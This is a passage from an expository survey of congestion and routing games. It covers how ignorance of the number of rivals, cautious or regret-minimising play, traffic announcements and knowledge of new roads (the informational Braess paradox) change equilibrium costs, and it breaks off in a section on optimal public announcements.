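Some players can divide their traffic among several routes, as a haulage firm does with its lorries. In *Two-terminal routing games with unknown active players* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009), each player has one unit of load to send from a common origin to a common destination. In the paper's example, the cost per unit on a link carrying a total load of x is x for one link and x + 1 for the other. If two players know that there are two of them, each sends 2/3 of their load over the cheaper link and has a total cost of 13/9, or about 1.444. If they know only that there are at most three players, each sends 5/8 over the cheaper link, which lowers the cost to 23/16, or 1.4375.

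With linear costs, on any network with one origin and one destination, the saving again grows until n = 2k − 1 and then shrinks. But players who split their load can be so cautious that ignorance raises their costs. On parallel links, for large enough k, the saving reaches zero at n = k(k + 1) − 1 and is negative beyond that. With ten active players, ignorance helps most when there are 19 potential players and raises costs when there are more than 109.

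In the example with two active players, the turning point is n = 5 potential players. As n grows further, each player's load approaches an even split and the cost approaches 1.5, so the loss from ignorance approaches 1/18, eight times the largest possible saving.

Splitting matters because players who send many lorries down one road count the delay that each lorry causes their other lorries, so they already account for part of the externality. If a link costs a·x + b per unit and each player sends a share f over it, players who prepare for n participants equalise (n + 1)af + b across the links in use. A planner would equalise 2kaf + b, where k is the actual number of participants. Players who know k therefore start with a weight of k + 1 on af, which is more than half the planner's weight of 2k.

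Small groups have less to gain from caution and can overshoot by more. When k players each act as though there were n, each takes a share of 1/(n + 1). Payoffs fall equally on either side of the best share, 1/(2k). Players who know k take 1/(k + 1), and they would do equally well taking 1/(k(k + 1)), which corresponds to n = k(k + 1) − 1. A player who is alone on the network already takes the full effect of their use into account, so ignorance can only hurt them.

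Ashlagi and colleagues use these results to advise an organiser who knows k. If players cannot split their load, an organiser who wants low costs should keep k secret, and one who collects the costs as revenue should announce it. If players can split their load, the organiser who wants low costs should keep k secret when n is not too large relative to k and announce it otherwise, while the one who collects revenue should do the opposite.

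Under the low-cost policy for players who can split their load, the organiser's silence implies that k is fairly large. Players who reason with probabilities would respond to this, but players who prepare for the worst have no reason to, because all n players might still be active. The organiser also cannot reach the peak by always announcing 2k − 1 as the maximum, because players who knew this rule could work out k.

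### Drivers who know the traffic only roughly

Meir and Parkes (2014), in *Congestion Games with Distance-Based Strict Uncertainty*, study a very large number of drivers, each with a negligible effect on traffic, who know roughly how much traffic each road has. If the usual load on a road is s, drivers believe today's load is between s/r and r·s. For example, if r = 2 and the usual load is 100 cars, they believe today's load could be anywhere from 50 to 200. If r = 1, they know the load exactly.

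Drivers who minimise their worst possible cost treat a road with travel time a·x + b as if its travel time were r·a·x + b. At r = 2, this is again the true travel time plus the optimal toll, so the equilibrium is the planner's optimum on every network with linear costs. The bound on the price of anarchy falls from the usual 4/3 at r = 1 to 1 at r = 2. For r above 2, the bound is r/2, and the price of anarchy reaches r²/(4(r − 1)) on some two-road networks.

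In Pigou's example, drivers with r = 2 therefore split evenly between the roads, which is optimal. But caution can do harm if the variable road takes only 3x/8 hours. That road then takes at most 22.5 minutes, and well-informed drivers all use it, which is also optimal. Drivers with r = 4 fear four times the usual traffic, so a third of them take the one-hour road instead, and the average trip lengthens to 30 minutes.

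Drivers may also differ in how uncertain they are. Meir and Parkes show that, on parallel roads with linear costs, the outcome for a mixed group of drivers is little worse than their bound for the worst level of uncertainty in the group. They first stated this for all networks with linear costs, but corrected it after Philip Brown pointed out a counterexample.

One objection is that drivers who make the same trip every day would learn the traffic, so r would fall to 1. Meir and Parkes reply that real traffic keeps fluctuating around its equilibrium. They concede that the total should be almost certain if many drivers choose independently, but they cite experiments by Kahneman and Tversky suggesting that people expect a quantity to vary in proportion to its size even when it doesn't. They also point out that nobody can choose r for the drivers, so a planner can't put the result at r = 2 into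 practice.

More recent work finds similar benefits when players guard against unexpected behaviour. In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025) let each player prepare for the worst behaviour within a set distance of the equilibrium. In their example of two drivers on a small road network, this caution shortens both trips.

*Strategically Robust Aggregative Games* (Feik, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to 100 electric cars that charge overnight. In one version, electricity has a fixed price until 1 a.m. and a price proportional to demand from 2 a.m. to 10 a.m. This is Pigou's example with hours in place of roads. Owners who treat the expected demand as certain charge only in the later hours, which raises the price there to match the earlier one. Together they pay a third more than necessary. At a moderate level of caution,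 they shift just enough charging to the earlier hours to minimize the total cost.

### When players minimise regret

Cautious players may care less about a high cost than about having made the wrong choice. A player's regret is the cost they incurred minus the lowest cost they could have incurred in the same circumstances. Hyafil and Boutilier's *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) defines a minimax-regret equilibrium as one in which each player minimises their largest possible regret, given the others' strategies.

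In the model of Meir and Parkes, a driver's regret is largest when the chosen road is as busy as it could be and the other is as quiet as it could be. With two roads and linear costs, drivers who minimise their worst regret act as if each load were at the midpoint of its range. If loads can range from 1/r to r times the usual load, that midpoint is (r + 1/r)/2 times the usual load. In Pigou's example, drivers reach the optimum when the midpoint is twice the usual load, which requires r to be 2 + √3, or about 3.73. Regret-minimisers therefore need much more uncertainty to reach the optimum than drivers who minimise their worst cost.

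| r | Average trip if drivers minimise worst cost | Average trip if drivers minimise worst regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 2 | 45 minutes | 50.4 minutes |
| 3.73 | 48.2 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 10 | 54.6 minutes | 50.5 minutes |

Extreme uncertainty also does less damage when drivers minimise regret than when they minimise their worst-case cost. In variants of Pigou's example with more or less traffic, the worst price of anarchy eventually grows like r/8 under regret minimisation, compared with r/4 under worst-case cost minimisation. Meir and Parkes leave open what happens on more complex networks.

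Ashlagi and colleagues name regret as a topic for future work on unknown numbers of players, but the regret version of the game is easy to solve for the resources that cost x and x + 1. If three active players know only that there are at most five, and each minimises their worst-case regret, they choose the resource that costs x with probability 0.683 and each have an expected cost of 2.451. This is lower than the 2.5 they would have if they knew their number, but higher than the 2.4375 they would have if they minimised their worst-case cost. The upper limit that gives three players the lowest expected cost is seven when they minimise regret, instead of five when they minimise cost.

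Not knowing how many rivals they face can also make players worse off. Regret-minimisers who know that there are at most three players, but not that all three are active, choose the lower-cost resource with probability 0.809 and incur a cost of 2.573. Players who minimise their worst-case cost would consider only the case where all three are active, and would incur a cost of 2.5. Regret-minimisers also consider the case where nobody else is active, in which they would regret avoiding the lower-cost resource.

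Pessimism about congestion therefore helps players in these models, and ignorance helps only when it makes them pessimistic. *Uncertainty in Multi-Commodity Routing Networks* (2017) similarly finds that uncertainty in routing games improves the equilibrium if players overestimate their costs and worsens it if they underestimate them. Ashlagi and colleagues acknowledge that preparing for the worst may be too conservative, and suggest studying players with a common prior about the number of rivals, as Alon and colleagues later did.

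## Does hiding the number of rivals still help when players have sound expectations?

In the worst-case results, hiding the number of players might help because the players are pessimistic, not because they don't know the number. One way to test this is to give them sound expectations, meaning a common prior that matches how often each number of players occurs. If hiding the number still lowers their costs, pessimism can't be the reason.

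### Linear costs

With linear costs, hiding the number of rivals no longer helps. Ashlagi and colleagues don't cover this case, but the result follows from their formula, (k − 1 + B)/A, for the equilibrium cost when k players know how many are playing.

Suppose that when k people take part, every group of k potential players is equally likely. Taking part is then evidence of a larger crowd, so a participant weights each k in proportion to k times its prior probability. Let m be a participant's expected number of rivals.

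Hiding the number of participants doesn't change players' average cost. If the organiser hides the number, all participants use the same probabilities p_j, and resource j has an expected cost of w_j(1) + m·d_j·p_j. Because costs are linear, this depends only on the average number of rivals, m. Equalising these costs across resources gives (m + B)/A, by the same steps as for a known number. If the organiser announces the number k, each player's expected cost is (k − 1 + B)/A, which also averages (m + B)/A because k − 1 averages m.

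The two resources again cost x and x + 1 with x users, and three or five players turn up with equal probability. A participant assigns probability 3/8 to there being three players and 5/8 to there being five, and so expects 3.25 rivals.

| | Cost per player if 3 turn up | Cost per player if 5 turn up | Average for a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players know the number | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.125 |
| Players know only the odds | 2.441 | 3.536 | 3.125 |
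| Players always prepare for 5 | 2.4375 | 3.5 | 3.102 |

Players who know only the odds gain when three turn up, because they have prepared for more, but they lose when five turn up, and the two effects cancel exactly. Players who always prepare for five gain when three turn up and lose nothing when five do, so in this example the benefit comes from pessimism.

The average cost per player has to be calculated from a participant's beliefs. Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020), in *Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games*, cite Roger Myerson's result that these match an outsider's beliefs only when the number of players follows a Poisson distribution. Hiding the number leaves the expected total cost over all players at 12.5, but it seems to lower the cost per player from 3 to 2.988 if the average uses the outsider's even odds.

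The result also requires every resource to be in use at every possible number of players. When few players turn up, they may all use the lowest-cost resource, and each extra player then raises the cost quickly. Once other resources come into use, extra players spread out and the cost rises more slowly. The equilibrium cost is therefore concave in the number of rivals, and announcing the number lowers the average cost whenever the possible numbers lie on both sides of a bend. For instance, if one or five players turn up with equal probability, a participant's average cost is 3.083 when they know the number and 3.167 when they don't.

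The same happens in large populations. *Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand* (Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two roads, where demand is either 1/2 or 1. One road has a cost equal to the traffic on it, and the other always costs 5/6. Announcing the demand lowers the expected total cost from 0.625 to 0.542, because some drivers then take the fixed-cost road when demand is high.

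In resource-selection games with linear costs and sound expectations, hiding the number of rivals never helps players who cannot coordinate and who care only about their average cost. Griesbach and colleagues extend this result to all series-parallel networks when there are very many small drivers. They also show that on every other kind of network, withholding some information about demand lowers the expected cost for some combinations of linear costs and demands.

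Research on auctions also finds that pessimism matters. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports that revealing the number of bidders doesn't change the seller's expected revenue if bidders are risk-neutral and value the item independently. If bidders prepare for the worst, the seller may gain by hiding the number.

Ashlagi and colleagues could reply that they built their model for players who have no probabilities for the number of rivals, and that assuming a common prior is a separate approach. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it limits where the theorem applies. The worst-case model is more likely to suit a visitor to the city, or a program connecting to an unfamiliar server, than a daily commuter.

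### Costs that rise faster than traffic

Hiding the number can help even players with sound expectations if costs are convex. Suppose many drivers, each adding negligible traffic, choose between road A, which takes x² hours, and road B, which takes 1 + y² hours, where x and y are the traffic on each. Total traffic is 1 on quiet days and 2 on busy days. Quiet days are twice as common, but twice as many people drive on busy days, so anyone driving considers the two equally likely.

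If drivers don't know whether a day is quiet or busy, 70% of them take A, and both roads take 1.225 hours on average. If a bulletin announces the traffic level, all drivers take A on quiet days, and the trip takes an hour. On busy days, 62.5% of them take A, and everyone's trip takes 1.5625 hours. The average trip with the bulletin takes 1.281 hours, over three minutes longer than without it.

The next table repeats the calculation for other cost functions, keeping the extra hour on road B.

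| Delay from congestion | Average trip if traffic level is hidden | Average trip if it is announced | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 1.192 | 1.183 | −0.7% |
| x | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| x² | 1.225 | 1.281 | +4.6% |
| x³ | 1.203 | 1.291 | +7.3% |

When delay grows with the square of traffic, doubling the traffic quadruples the delay on both roads, just as bad weather tripled it in the earlier example. News about the number of drivers therefore has the same effect as a weather forecast, and does harm only if the two roads have different travel times when empty.

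### The bar that must not overfill

The gains can be far larger when the cost jumps at some level of crowding. Alon and colleagues illustrate this with a modified El Farol bar with n potential guests. Going to the bar costs each guest nothing if at most n − 2 people go, and 1 if n − 1 go. If all n go, the police close the bar, which costs each guest a prohibitive amount M. Staying home always costs 2. With probability 1/n³, all n people are in town. Otherwise, exactly one person, chosen uniformly at random, is away.

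Suppose first that everyone hears how many people are in town. On a typical evening, n − 1 people are in town, so the bar cannot overfill. Going costs each person at most 1, which is less than the cost of staying home, so they all go and the total cost is n − 1.

If they don't know the number, they can't all plan to go, because there is a small risk of a closure. In the only pure equilibrium, apart from swapping people's roles, one person always stays home and the rest go whenever they are in town. Usually one of the regular guests is away, so the other n − 2 have no cost and the person at home has a cost of 2. About one evening in n, the person who would have stayed home is away, and the n − 1 guests each have a cost of 1. The expected total cost is therefore about 3. With 100 people it is 2.97, compared with 99 when they know the number.

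The loss from closure, M, has to be extremely large for this to work. With 100 people, the chance that everyone is in town is one in a million, so M must exceed about 990,000 to keep the last person at home. Nobody ever suffers this loss in equilibrium, whether or not they know how many people are in town.

The players must also know which of them will stay home. Alon and colleagues consider only pure equilibria, which specify this. If everyone goes with the same probability, the result reverses. They can't all go for certain, so each must be willing to stay home and has an expected cost of exactly 2. Hiding the number then roughly doubles the total cost, from n − 1 to 2(n − 1). In this example, hiding the number helps only players who can coordinate, whereas in the worst-case model with linear costs it helped players who could not.

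### How large the gain and the loss can be

Alon and colleagues state that hiding the number of rivals, fully or partly, can lower the total cost by at most a factor of n, in any resource-selection game and under any prior. They measure the value of ignorance as the ratio between the total costs of the worst pure equilibria under full disclosure and under silence. Their short paper omits most proofs, including this one, but the bound is easy to derive when every player can use every resource and costs never fall as use rises.

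When at most n players take part and they know their number, the total cost of any equilibrium is at most n times that of any other way of dividing the same players among the resources. If the two divisions differ, some resource has more users in the other division than in the equilibrium. Each player in the equilibrium could have joined that resource at a cost no higher than its users bear in the other division. So each player's equilibrium cost is at most the other division's total cost, and adding this up over at most n players gives the bound. Neither a disclosure policy nor a planner who assigns the players can therefore reduce the total cost by more than a factor of n.

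The bar example comes within a constant factor of this limit, but its guests' absences are correlated because two people are never away on the same evening. According to Alon and colleagues, a similar example with independent participation gives a ratio that grows like n/log n, which is still nearly proportional to n.

They also note that revealing information typically helps, and that there is no limit to how much it can help. For example, suppose two neighbours share a lane that takes no time for one car, but where two cars would collide and lose 1,000 hours each. A detour takes one hour. On 99 days in 100, only one of them drives, with each equally likely to do so. On the remaining day, both drive. If they know when they are alone, one of them takes the detour only on the day when both drive, and their expected total is 0.01 hours. If they don't know, one of them always takes the detour,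 even when alone, and the expected total is 0.505 hours, about 50 times as much. If both drove only one day in 1,000, the ratio would be about 500.

### Announcing only whether a threshold has been reached

Alon and colleagues state that a threshold signal, such as "at least t players", can do far better than either revealing nothing or full disclosure. They claim that for every n there is a game with two resources and independent participation in which, compared with full disclosure, revealing nothing barely lowers costs, but the right threshold signal lowers them by a factor of at least the order of n/log n. They don't describe the game, but a variant of the bar with correlated participation shows how a threshold signal can outperform both alternatives.

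Suppose a festival brings 100 visitors to town one evening in 1,000, and all 100 locals are there too. Nothing changes on other evenings. The bar still closes if 100 or more people go.

| What people hear | Expected total cost in the worst pure equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 198 |
| The exact number in town | 99 |
| Whether at least 101 people are in town | 3.3 |

If people hear nothing about the number of rivals, 99 visitors may fill the bar on festival evenings. A local who went would risk a closure, so all the locals stay home all year. If people hear the exact number, the locals fill the bar on ordinary evenings and each incur a cost of 1. With the threshold signal, the locals learn that it isn't a festival evening, but not whether one of them is away, so one local still stays home as a precaution.

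The comparison with silence depends on using the worst equilibrium. If the visitors always left the bar to the locals, the cost under silence would also be 3.3. The threshold signal does as well as the best equilibrium under silence, without relying on the visitors to choose to stay away.

Doubt about who will take part can also remove bad equilibria by itself. *Congestion Games with Agent Failures*, a 2012 paper whose model Alon and colleagues extend, lets each player fail to show up with some probability. When this probability is negligible, no new equilibria appear, because a player who gains by switching still gains after a tiny change in expected costs. But an equilibrium in which a player is indifferent about switching may disappear. The worst equilibrium can therefore become less costly but not more.

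Worst-case inefficiency falls further when absences are more common. In *Price of Anarchy in Bernoulli Congestion Games with Affine Costs*, Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2019) study games with linear costs in which each player may use several resources and takes part independently of the others. The price of anarchy is at most 5/2 if everyone certainly takes part, 5/3 if each player does so with probability 1/2, and 4/3 if that probability is at most 1/4. But the planner used as the benchmark doesn't know who will turn up either, and lower participation also means less traffic. The bounds therefore don't show whether an organiser who knows the number of players should announce it.

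### Bayesian ignorance

*Bayesian Ignorance* (Alon, Emek and colleagues, 2010) proposes a measure of how social cost changes when players don't know each other's types, such as where they need to travel. Each player knows their own type but has only a common prior over everyone else's. The measure divides the expected social cost in this situation by the expected social cost when everyone knows all the types, so a ratio below 1 means that ignorance helps. An uncertain number of players is a special case, because one possible type is a player who doesn't need to go anywhere.

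The paper applies the measure to network cost-sharing games, where players buy the links they need and split the price of each link equally among its buyers. Extra users therefore make a link cheaper, the opposite of congestion. In one example, k − 1 players start from the same place and have different destinations. Player i can buy a private link to its destination for 1/i, or share a link that costs slightly more than 1 and leads to a hub with free connections to all the destinations. One more player needs to reach the hub with probability 1/2, and otherwise needs no links.

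If the others don't know whether this player needs the hub, the chance of an extra contributor is enough to make them all share the link, for a total cost of about 1. If they know that the player won't contribute, they all end up buying private links. The shared link would cost each of the k − 1 others slightly more than 1/(k − 1), so the player whose private link costs exactly that leaves. This raises the cost for those who remain, so the next player leaves, and so on until no one shares. The total cost is then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1), which is about 5.2 with 100 such players. Averaging this with the cases where the extra player contributes gives about 3.1.

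Every equilibrium under ignorance is therefore better than the average of the best equilibria under full knowledge, a stronger finding than a comparison of worst equilibria. The paper also works out how much ignorance can help or hurt k players on networks with one-way links:

| Outcomes compared | Largest possible gain from ignorance | Largest possible loss from ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible social cost | None | Factor of order k |
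| Best equilibria | Factor of order log k | Factor of order k |
| Worst equilibria | Factor of order k | Factor of order k |

In the first row, all players want to minimise the total cost, and a team with a shared goal can never gain from ignorance. Ignorance helps in the other two rows because selfish players respond to the information in ways that raise the total cost. *Bayesian Generalized Network Design* (2019) later applied the framework to routing problems in which costs rise faster than the load on a link. Its players also all want to minimise the total cost, so the question is how closely they can approach the full-information optimum without knowing one another's routes.

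## Can learning of a new option harm the people who learn of it?

A navigation app can show drivers roads that are new to them, as well as report how slow or busy familiar roads are. On some road networks, learning of a new road makes those drivers' trips take longer. This cannot happen when the roads are parallel, as in a resource-selection game, but the information can still raise the average travel time by slowing everyone else.

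### Braess' network

The standard example goes back to the mathematician Dietrich Braess in 1968. Many drivers travel from home to work by one of two routes, each made up of a narrow road and a wide one. A narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, and a wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. In equilibrium the drivers split evenly, and every trip takes 1.5 hours.

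Now suppose a link that takes no time joins the midpoints of the two routes, so that drivers can take both narrow roads and neither wide one. When drivers are split evenly between the original routes, this new trip would take only an hour, so drivers switch to it. In equilibrium, all drivers take it, and the trip takes 2 hours. Switching back to a wide road would not save a driver any time, because it takes an hour, the same as a crowded narrow road.

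If each old route carries a fraction a of the drivers and the rest use the link, the average trip takes 2 − 2a + 2a² hours. This is lowest when a is 1/2, so even a planner minimizing the average travel time would leave the link unused.

Braess thought of the link as a newly built road. Gu and Zhang (2026), in *On Information Controls*, treat it as an existing road that drivers have just heard of. Learning of the road raises travel times by as much as building it would. As with the bulletin on two roads, the potential that drivers jointly minimise falls, here from 1.25 to 1, even though the average trip gets longer.

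If only a share s of the drivers know of the link, those drivers all use it and take 1 + s hours, while the others take 1.5 + s/2 hours.

| Share who know of the link | Hours for those who know | Hours for the others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1/4 | 1.25 | 1.625 | 1.53 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.625 |
| 3/4 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 1.78 |
| All | 2 | – | 2 |

Drivers who know of the link always have shorter trips than those who don't, so nobody would choose to forget it. But once more than half of all drivers know of it, even those who know have longer trips than they did when nobody knew.

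### Drivers who know different roads

Acemoglu and colleagues study drivers who share an origin and a destination but know different roads. Each type of driver has an information set, the set of roads that type knows, and can only take routes made up of those roads. In an information-constrained Wardrop equilibrium, no driver could save time by switching to another route they know. Such an equilibrium always exists, and if there are several, each type's travel time is the same in all of them.

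The informational Braess' paradox occurs when one type of driver learns of more roads, nobody else learns anything, and that type's travel time goes up. Braess' original paradox is the case with only one type. In the table above, the informational paradox occurs whenever a single group of more than half the drivers learns of the link.

The original paradox cannot occur on series-parallel networks, a result that Acemoglu and colleagues credit to Igal Milchtaich, but the informational paradox can. They give an example in which roads A and B lead to a point we can picture as a bridge, roads C and D lead from there to the destination, and a bypass avoids the bridge. Suppose 3,250 commuters know B, C and the bypass, 1,000 visitors know A, D and the bypass, and the commuters then learn of A.

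| Road | Hours with x thousand drivers | Who uses it before | Who uses it after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, to the bridge | x/2 | 1,000 visitors | 1,500 commuters |
| B, to the bridge | x + 3/4 | 750 commuters | Nobody |
| C, from the bridge | 4x/3 | 750 commuters | 1,500 commuters |
| D, from the bridge | 2 | 1,000 visitors | Nobody |
| Bypass | x | 2,500 commuters | 1,750 commuters and 1,000 visitors |

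Every trip takes 2.5 hours before the commuters learn of the new option and 2.75 hours after. Commuters who cross the bridge now reach it by A, which slows the visitors' route. The visitors therefore move to the bypass, where most of the commuters drive, and the added traffic slows that route too.

### Which networks are safe

A network is linearly independent if every route includes at least one road that no other route uses. Parallel roads qualify because each road is its own route. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the informational paradox is impossible in a network, whatever the travel times and information sets, if and only if the network consists of one linearly independent part or several joined end to end.

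For example, suppose three parallel roads lead from home to a bridge, and two parallel roads lead from the bridge to work. Every road is shared by at least two of the six routes, so the whole network is not linearly independent. But each half is linearly independent, so the network is safe. Adding a bypass around the bridge makes it unsafe, because drivers can then switch between the bypass and the bridge routes, as the visitors did.

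The proof is easiest to follow for parallel roads. Suppose some drivers learned of a new road and their trips got longer. We can sort the roads into those that became slower and those that did not.

- Drivers whose trips got longer must all have come from roads that became slower, since otherwise they could have stayed where they were.
- Drivers whose trips did not get longer cannot now be on a road that became slower. They learned nothing new, so they already knew that road when it was faster, and their old trips would have been shorter than their new ones.

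Everyone whose trip got longer used to take one of the roads that became slower, and only people whose trips got longer take those roads now. The total traffic on those roads has therefore not risen, so at least one of them has no more traffic than before. But that road cannot have become slower, which is a contradiction.

In other linearly independent networks, routes may share a stretch of road, so drivers on other routes could slow a route by crowding it. Acemoglu and colleagues handle this by induction on the number of roads, reapplying the argument to the smaller network that begins or ends at the shared stretch. When parts are joined end to end, each part is in equilibrium on its own, and a driver's total time is the sum of the times in each part. The total could be longer only if the time in at least one part were longer, which the proof has already ruled out.

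To show that every other network is unsafe, they prove that each one contains at least one of nine small patterns: Braess' network, the bridge with a bypass, and seven variations on that bridge. For each pattern, some choice of travel times and information sets produces the paradox. To extend the example to the full network, they divide a road's travel time in two wherever the full network splits that road, hide every additional road from all drivers, and let everyone use any extra stretch at the start or end. These steps don't change how drivers choose within the pattern.

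### What happens when everyone gets the full map

A weaker condition is enough if only one type of driver does not already know every road, and that type then learns of them all. Acemoglu and colleagues show that in this case the paradox is impossible exactly when the network is series-parallel.

It matters that only one type is missing roads. In the bridge example, both groups are missing roads, and if all 4,250 drivers received a complete map at once, every trip would again take 2.75 hours instead of 2.5. All five possible routes would then take equally long, so no driver would have a reason to switch. So even on a series-parallel network, a complete map can slow everyone down if different drivers were missing different roads.

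When travel times are linear, learning of new roads can lengthen the average trip by at most a third, which is the increase Braess' link causes. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the average trip in their equilibrium takes at most 4/3 as long as under a planner who can send drivers only along roads they know. This is the same worst case as in the standard model, where everyone knows every road. The limit on the harm follows because such a planner does at least as well when drivers know more roads.

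Some groups can fare worse than the average. In a version of Pigou's example, a quarter of the drivers know only the variable road and the rest know both roads. Everyone ends up on the variable road, so the drivers who know only that road take an hour, twice as long as under the planner's split.

### How common is the harm?

Acemoglu and colleagues infer that, because few real road networks are a series of linearly independent parts, the paradox is hard to rule out in practice and route guidance may make traffic worse. The theorem does not guarantee that real cities will avoid the paradox, since a single bypass around a bridge breaks its condition. For drivers with many different origins and destinations, the paper gives only a sufficient condition, which is even stricter.

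The theorem shows that some combinations of travel times and information sets produce the paradox on an unsafe network, but it doesn't show that the paradox is likely. There are infinitely many such combinations, but they could still be a small fraction of all the possibilities. The construction for large networks also leaves most of the roads unknown to everyone, which is unrealistic for a city with navigation apps. The paper leaves open how likely the harmful travel times are and whether the paradox can be detected on real roads.

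Even in Braess' network, the harm depends on how many people drive. Suppose each narrow road takes x hours when its traffic is x, and the total traffic varies.

| Total traffic | Hours if nobody knows of the link | Hours if everyone does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

The link shortens trips when traffic is below 2/3 and lengthens them when traffic is between 2/3 and 2. Above 2, the narrow roads are so slow that nobody would use both, so the link makes no difference. The same link could therefore help at noon and do harm at five o'clock, when traffic is heavier.

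*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) describes the original paradox as neither rare nor anomalous under realistic assumptions, and reports that it has occurred in New York, Boston and Seoul. These claims are about added road capacity, so they don't establish how often drivers lose time by learning of a road that was already there.

### Does live traffic information remove the paradox?

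*Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (Bittihn and Schadschneider, 2020) tests whether drivers with good traffic information avoid the link when it is crowded. Its simulated cars move forward one cell at a time and only if the next cell is empty, so queues can spread from one road to another, which Braess' formulas don't allow.

The simulated drivers knew all the roads and tried to pick the fastest route nine times in ten. In some runs they relied on forecasts like those from a navigation app, calculated from the number of cars currently on each road. In others they relied on their own travel times, mainly from their last 30 trips. The table shows equilibrium travel times, in simulation steps, for four combinations of traffic and link length. It also shows whether the link made trips faster or slower when drivers chose their own routes.

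| Cars | Length of link in cells | Equilibrium without link | Equilibrium with link | Effect of link with app-like forecasts | Effect of link with own memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 97 | 692 | 615 | Faster | Faster |
| 154 | 339 | 691 | 670 | Slower | Faster |
| 248 | 37 | 764 | 895 to 978 | Slower | Slower |
| 712 | 218 | 1,991 | 2,177 | Slower on two of three routes | Slower |

Neither kind of information removed the paradox in cases where the equilibrium calculation predicted it. With 154 cars, the forecasts even made an otherwise helpful link harmful. In that case, the forecasts were off by up to almost 30%, and drivers kept switching back and forth between routes, so traffic matched the equilibrium only on average.

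In *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox*, Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020) then mixed drivers who used forecasts with drivers who didn't in the 248-car case. The link made trips slower whether none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the drivers used forecasts. Drivers also changed routes more often as the share using forecasts grew.

The programmers programmed these drivers to look for the fastest route, so it isn't surprising that they ended up near equilibrium. The simulations also cover only a few settings on a network designed to show the paradox. They are good evidence that traffic information doesn't eliminate the paradox, but not good evidence that the paradox is common.

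### Parallel options and the people who already use them

For plain parallel resources, the theorem guarantees that learning of a new resource never harms those who learn of it, at least when there are very many small players, but it doesn't rule out harm to other players.

In Pigou's example, suppose half the drivers know of the variable road and the other half know only the road that takes an hour. This is the planner's split, and the average trip takes 45 minutes. If another quarter of the drivers learn of the variable road, they save 15 minutes each. But those who already used it lose 15 minutes each, and there are twice as many of them, so the average rises to 48.75 minutes. When the last quarter learn of it too, they gain nothing, and everyone's trip takes an hour.

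Alqithami (2026), in *Endogenous Information in Routing Games*, uses the same example in reverse, with half the drivers forgetting a road. He defines a "Recall Braess Paradox", which occurs when better recall raises the social cost, regardless of which drivers bear it. For some travel times, this paradox can occur in any network with at least two routes, including two parallel roads.

The loss can also be far larger than in the linear case. If the variable road takes x¹⁰ hours and a fifth of the drivers don't know of it, the others' trips take about 6 minutes and the average trip takes about 17. Once everyone knows of it, every trip takes an hour.

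*Epistemic Horizon Minority Games* (Alpay and Sarıoğlu, 2026) studies options that lose value as more people learn of them, such as a quiet route or a little-known bet. An option's payoff is a fixed value minus c times the share of players who choose it, and players can choose only options they know about. If news of an option draws in an extra share δ of the players, its payoff falls by cδ. This drop, which the paper calls the target price of information, follows directly from the assumption that crowding lowers payoffs.

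The more useful finding is that the target price can be a poor guide to welfare, the total payoff of all players. If the players who move leave an option with value v_b and share x_b for one with value v_r and share x_r, welfare changes by

δ(v_r − v_b) − 2cδ(x_r − x_b + δ).

In one of the paper's examples, with c = 1, a tenth of the players use the revealed option, nine tenths use the other, and the revealed option is worth 1 more. If another fifth of all players move to the revealed option, the payoff from using it falls by 0.2, but welfare rises by 0.44. In another example, the two options are worth the same and four fifths of the players already use the revealed one. If another tenth of all players join them, the payoff from using it falls by only 0.1, but welfare falls by 0.14.

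The second example works only if players choose badly, because those who move leave an uncrowded option for a crowded one of equal value. The model allows this, since its players make errors and may be drawn to an option by desire. But welfare can also fall when everyone chooses well. Suppose one option is worth 1 and another 1.4, again with c = 1, and only 60 of 100 players know of the better one. They get 0.8 each, and the other 40 get 0.6. If those 40 learn of it, ten of them switch and everyone gets 0.7. The 40 who learned gain 0.1 each, the 60 who already knew lose 0.1 each, and the average falls from 0.72 to 0.7.

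Alpay and Sarıoğlu also simulated 501 players. As the share who knew of a hidden option rose from 3% to 100%, the option's payoff fell from 1.152 to 0.755. In another test, they revealed an option to everyone partway through the game, and its payoff fell by about 0.34. When everyone had known of it from the start, its payoff barely changed over the same period. These figures measure only the revealed option's payoff, and the simulations don't use data on how people behave.

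Someone who wants to prevent such losses might look for the smallest disclosure that could cause one, meaning the fewest groups that, if told about an option, would lower its payoff by a given amount. Alpay and Sarıoğlu prove that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their proof uses the set cover problem, which is to find the fewest groups that together include everyone. They make the option so attractive that everyone who hears of it takes it, and they choose the harmful drop in payoff so that it occurs only when all players take the option. Finding the smallest harmful disclosure then means solving set cover.

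The result concerns large cases, and with six groups it is feasible to check every combination. It also counts only a lower payoff on the revealed option as harm. In the proof, every player prefers that option even when it is full, so the disclosure counted as harmful leaves them all better off.

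## What is the best that a public announcement can do?

A planner who can speak only in public can always announce the truth, say nothing, or choose a policy in between, such as announcing the truth only on some days or using one vague message for several states. There are infinitely many such policies, but a graph of equilibrium cost against the players' beliefs shows which one is best.

### Plotting cost against belief

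Suppose a day can be good or bad, and drivers think the two equally likely. A public message changes the probability they assign to a bad day, and they settle into the equilibrium for that belief. Because drivers know the planner's policy, the planner cannot mislead them on average. The new probabilities, weighted by how often the planner sends each message, must average to 1/2.

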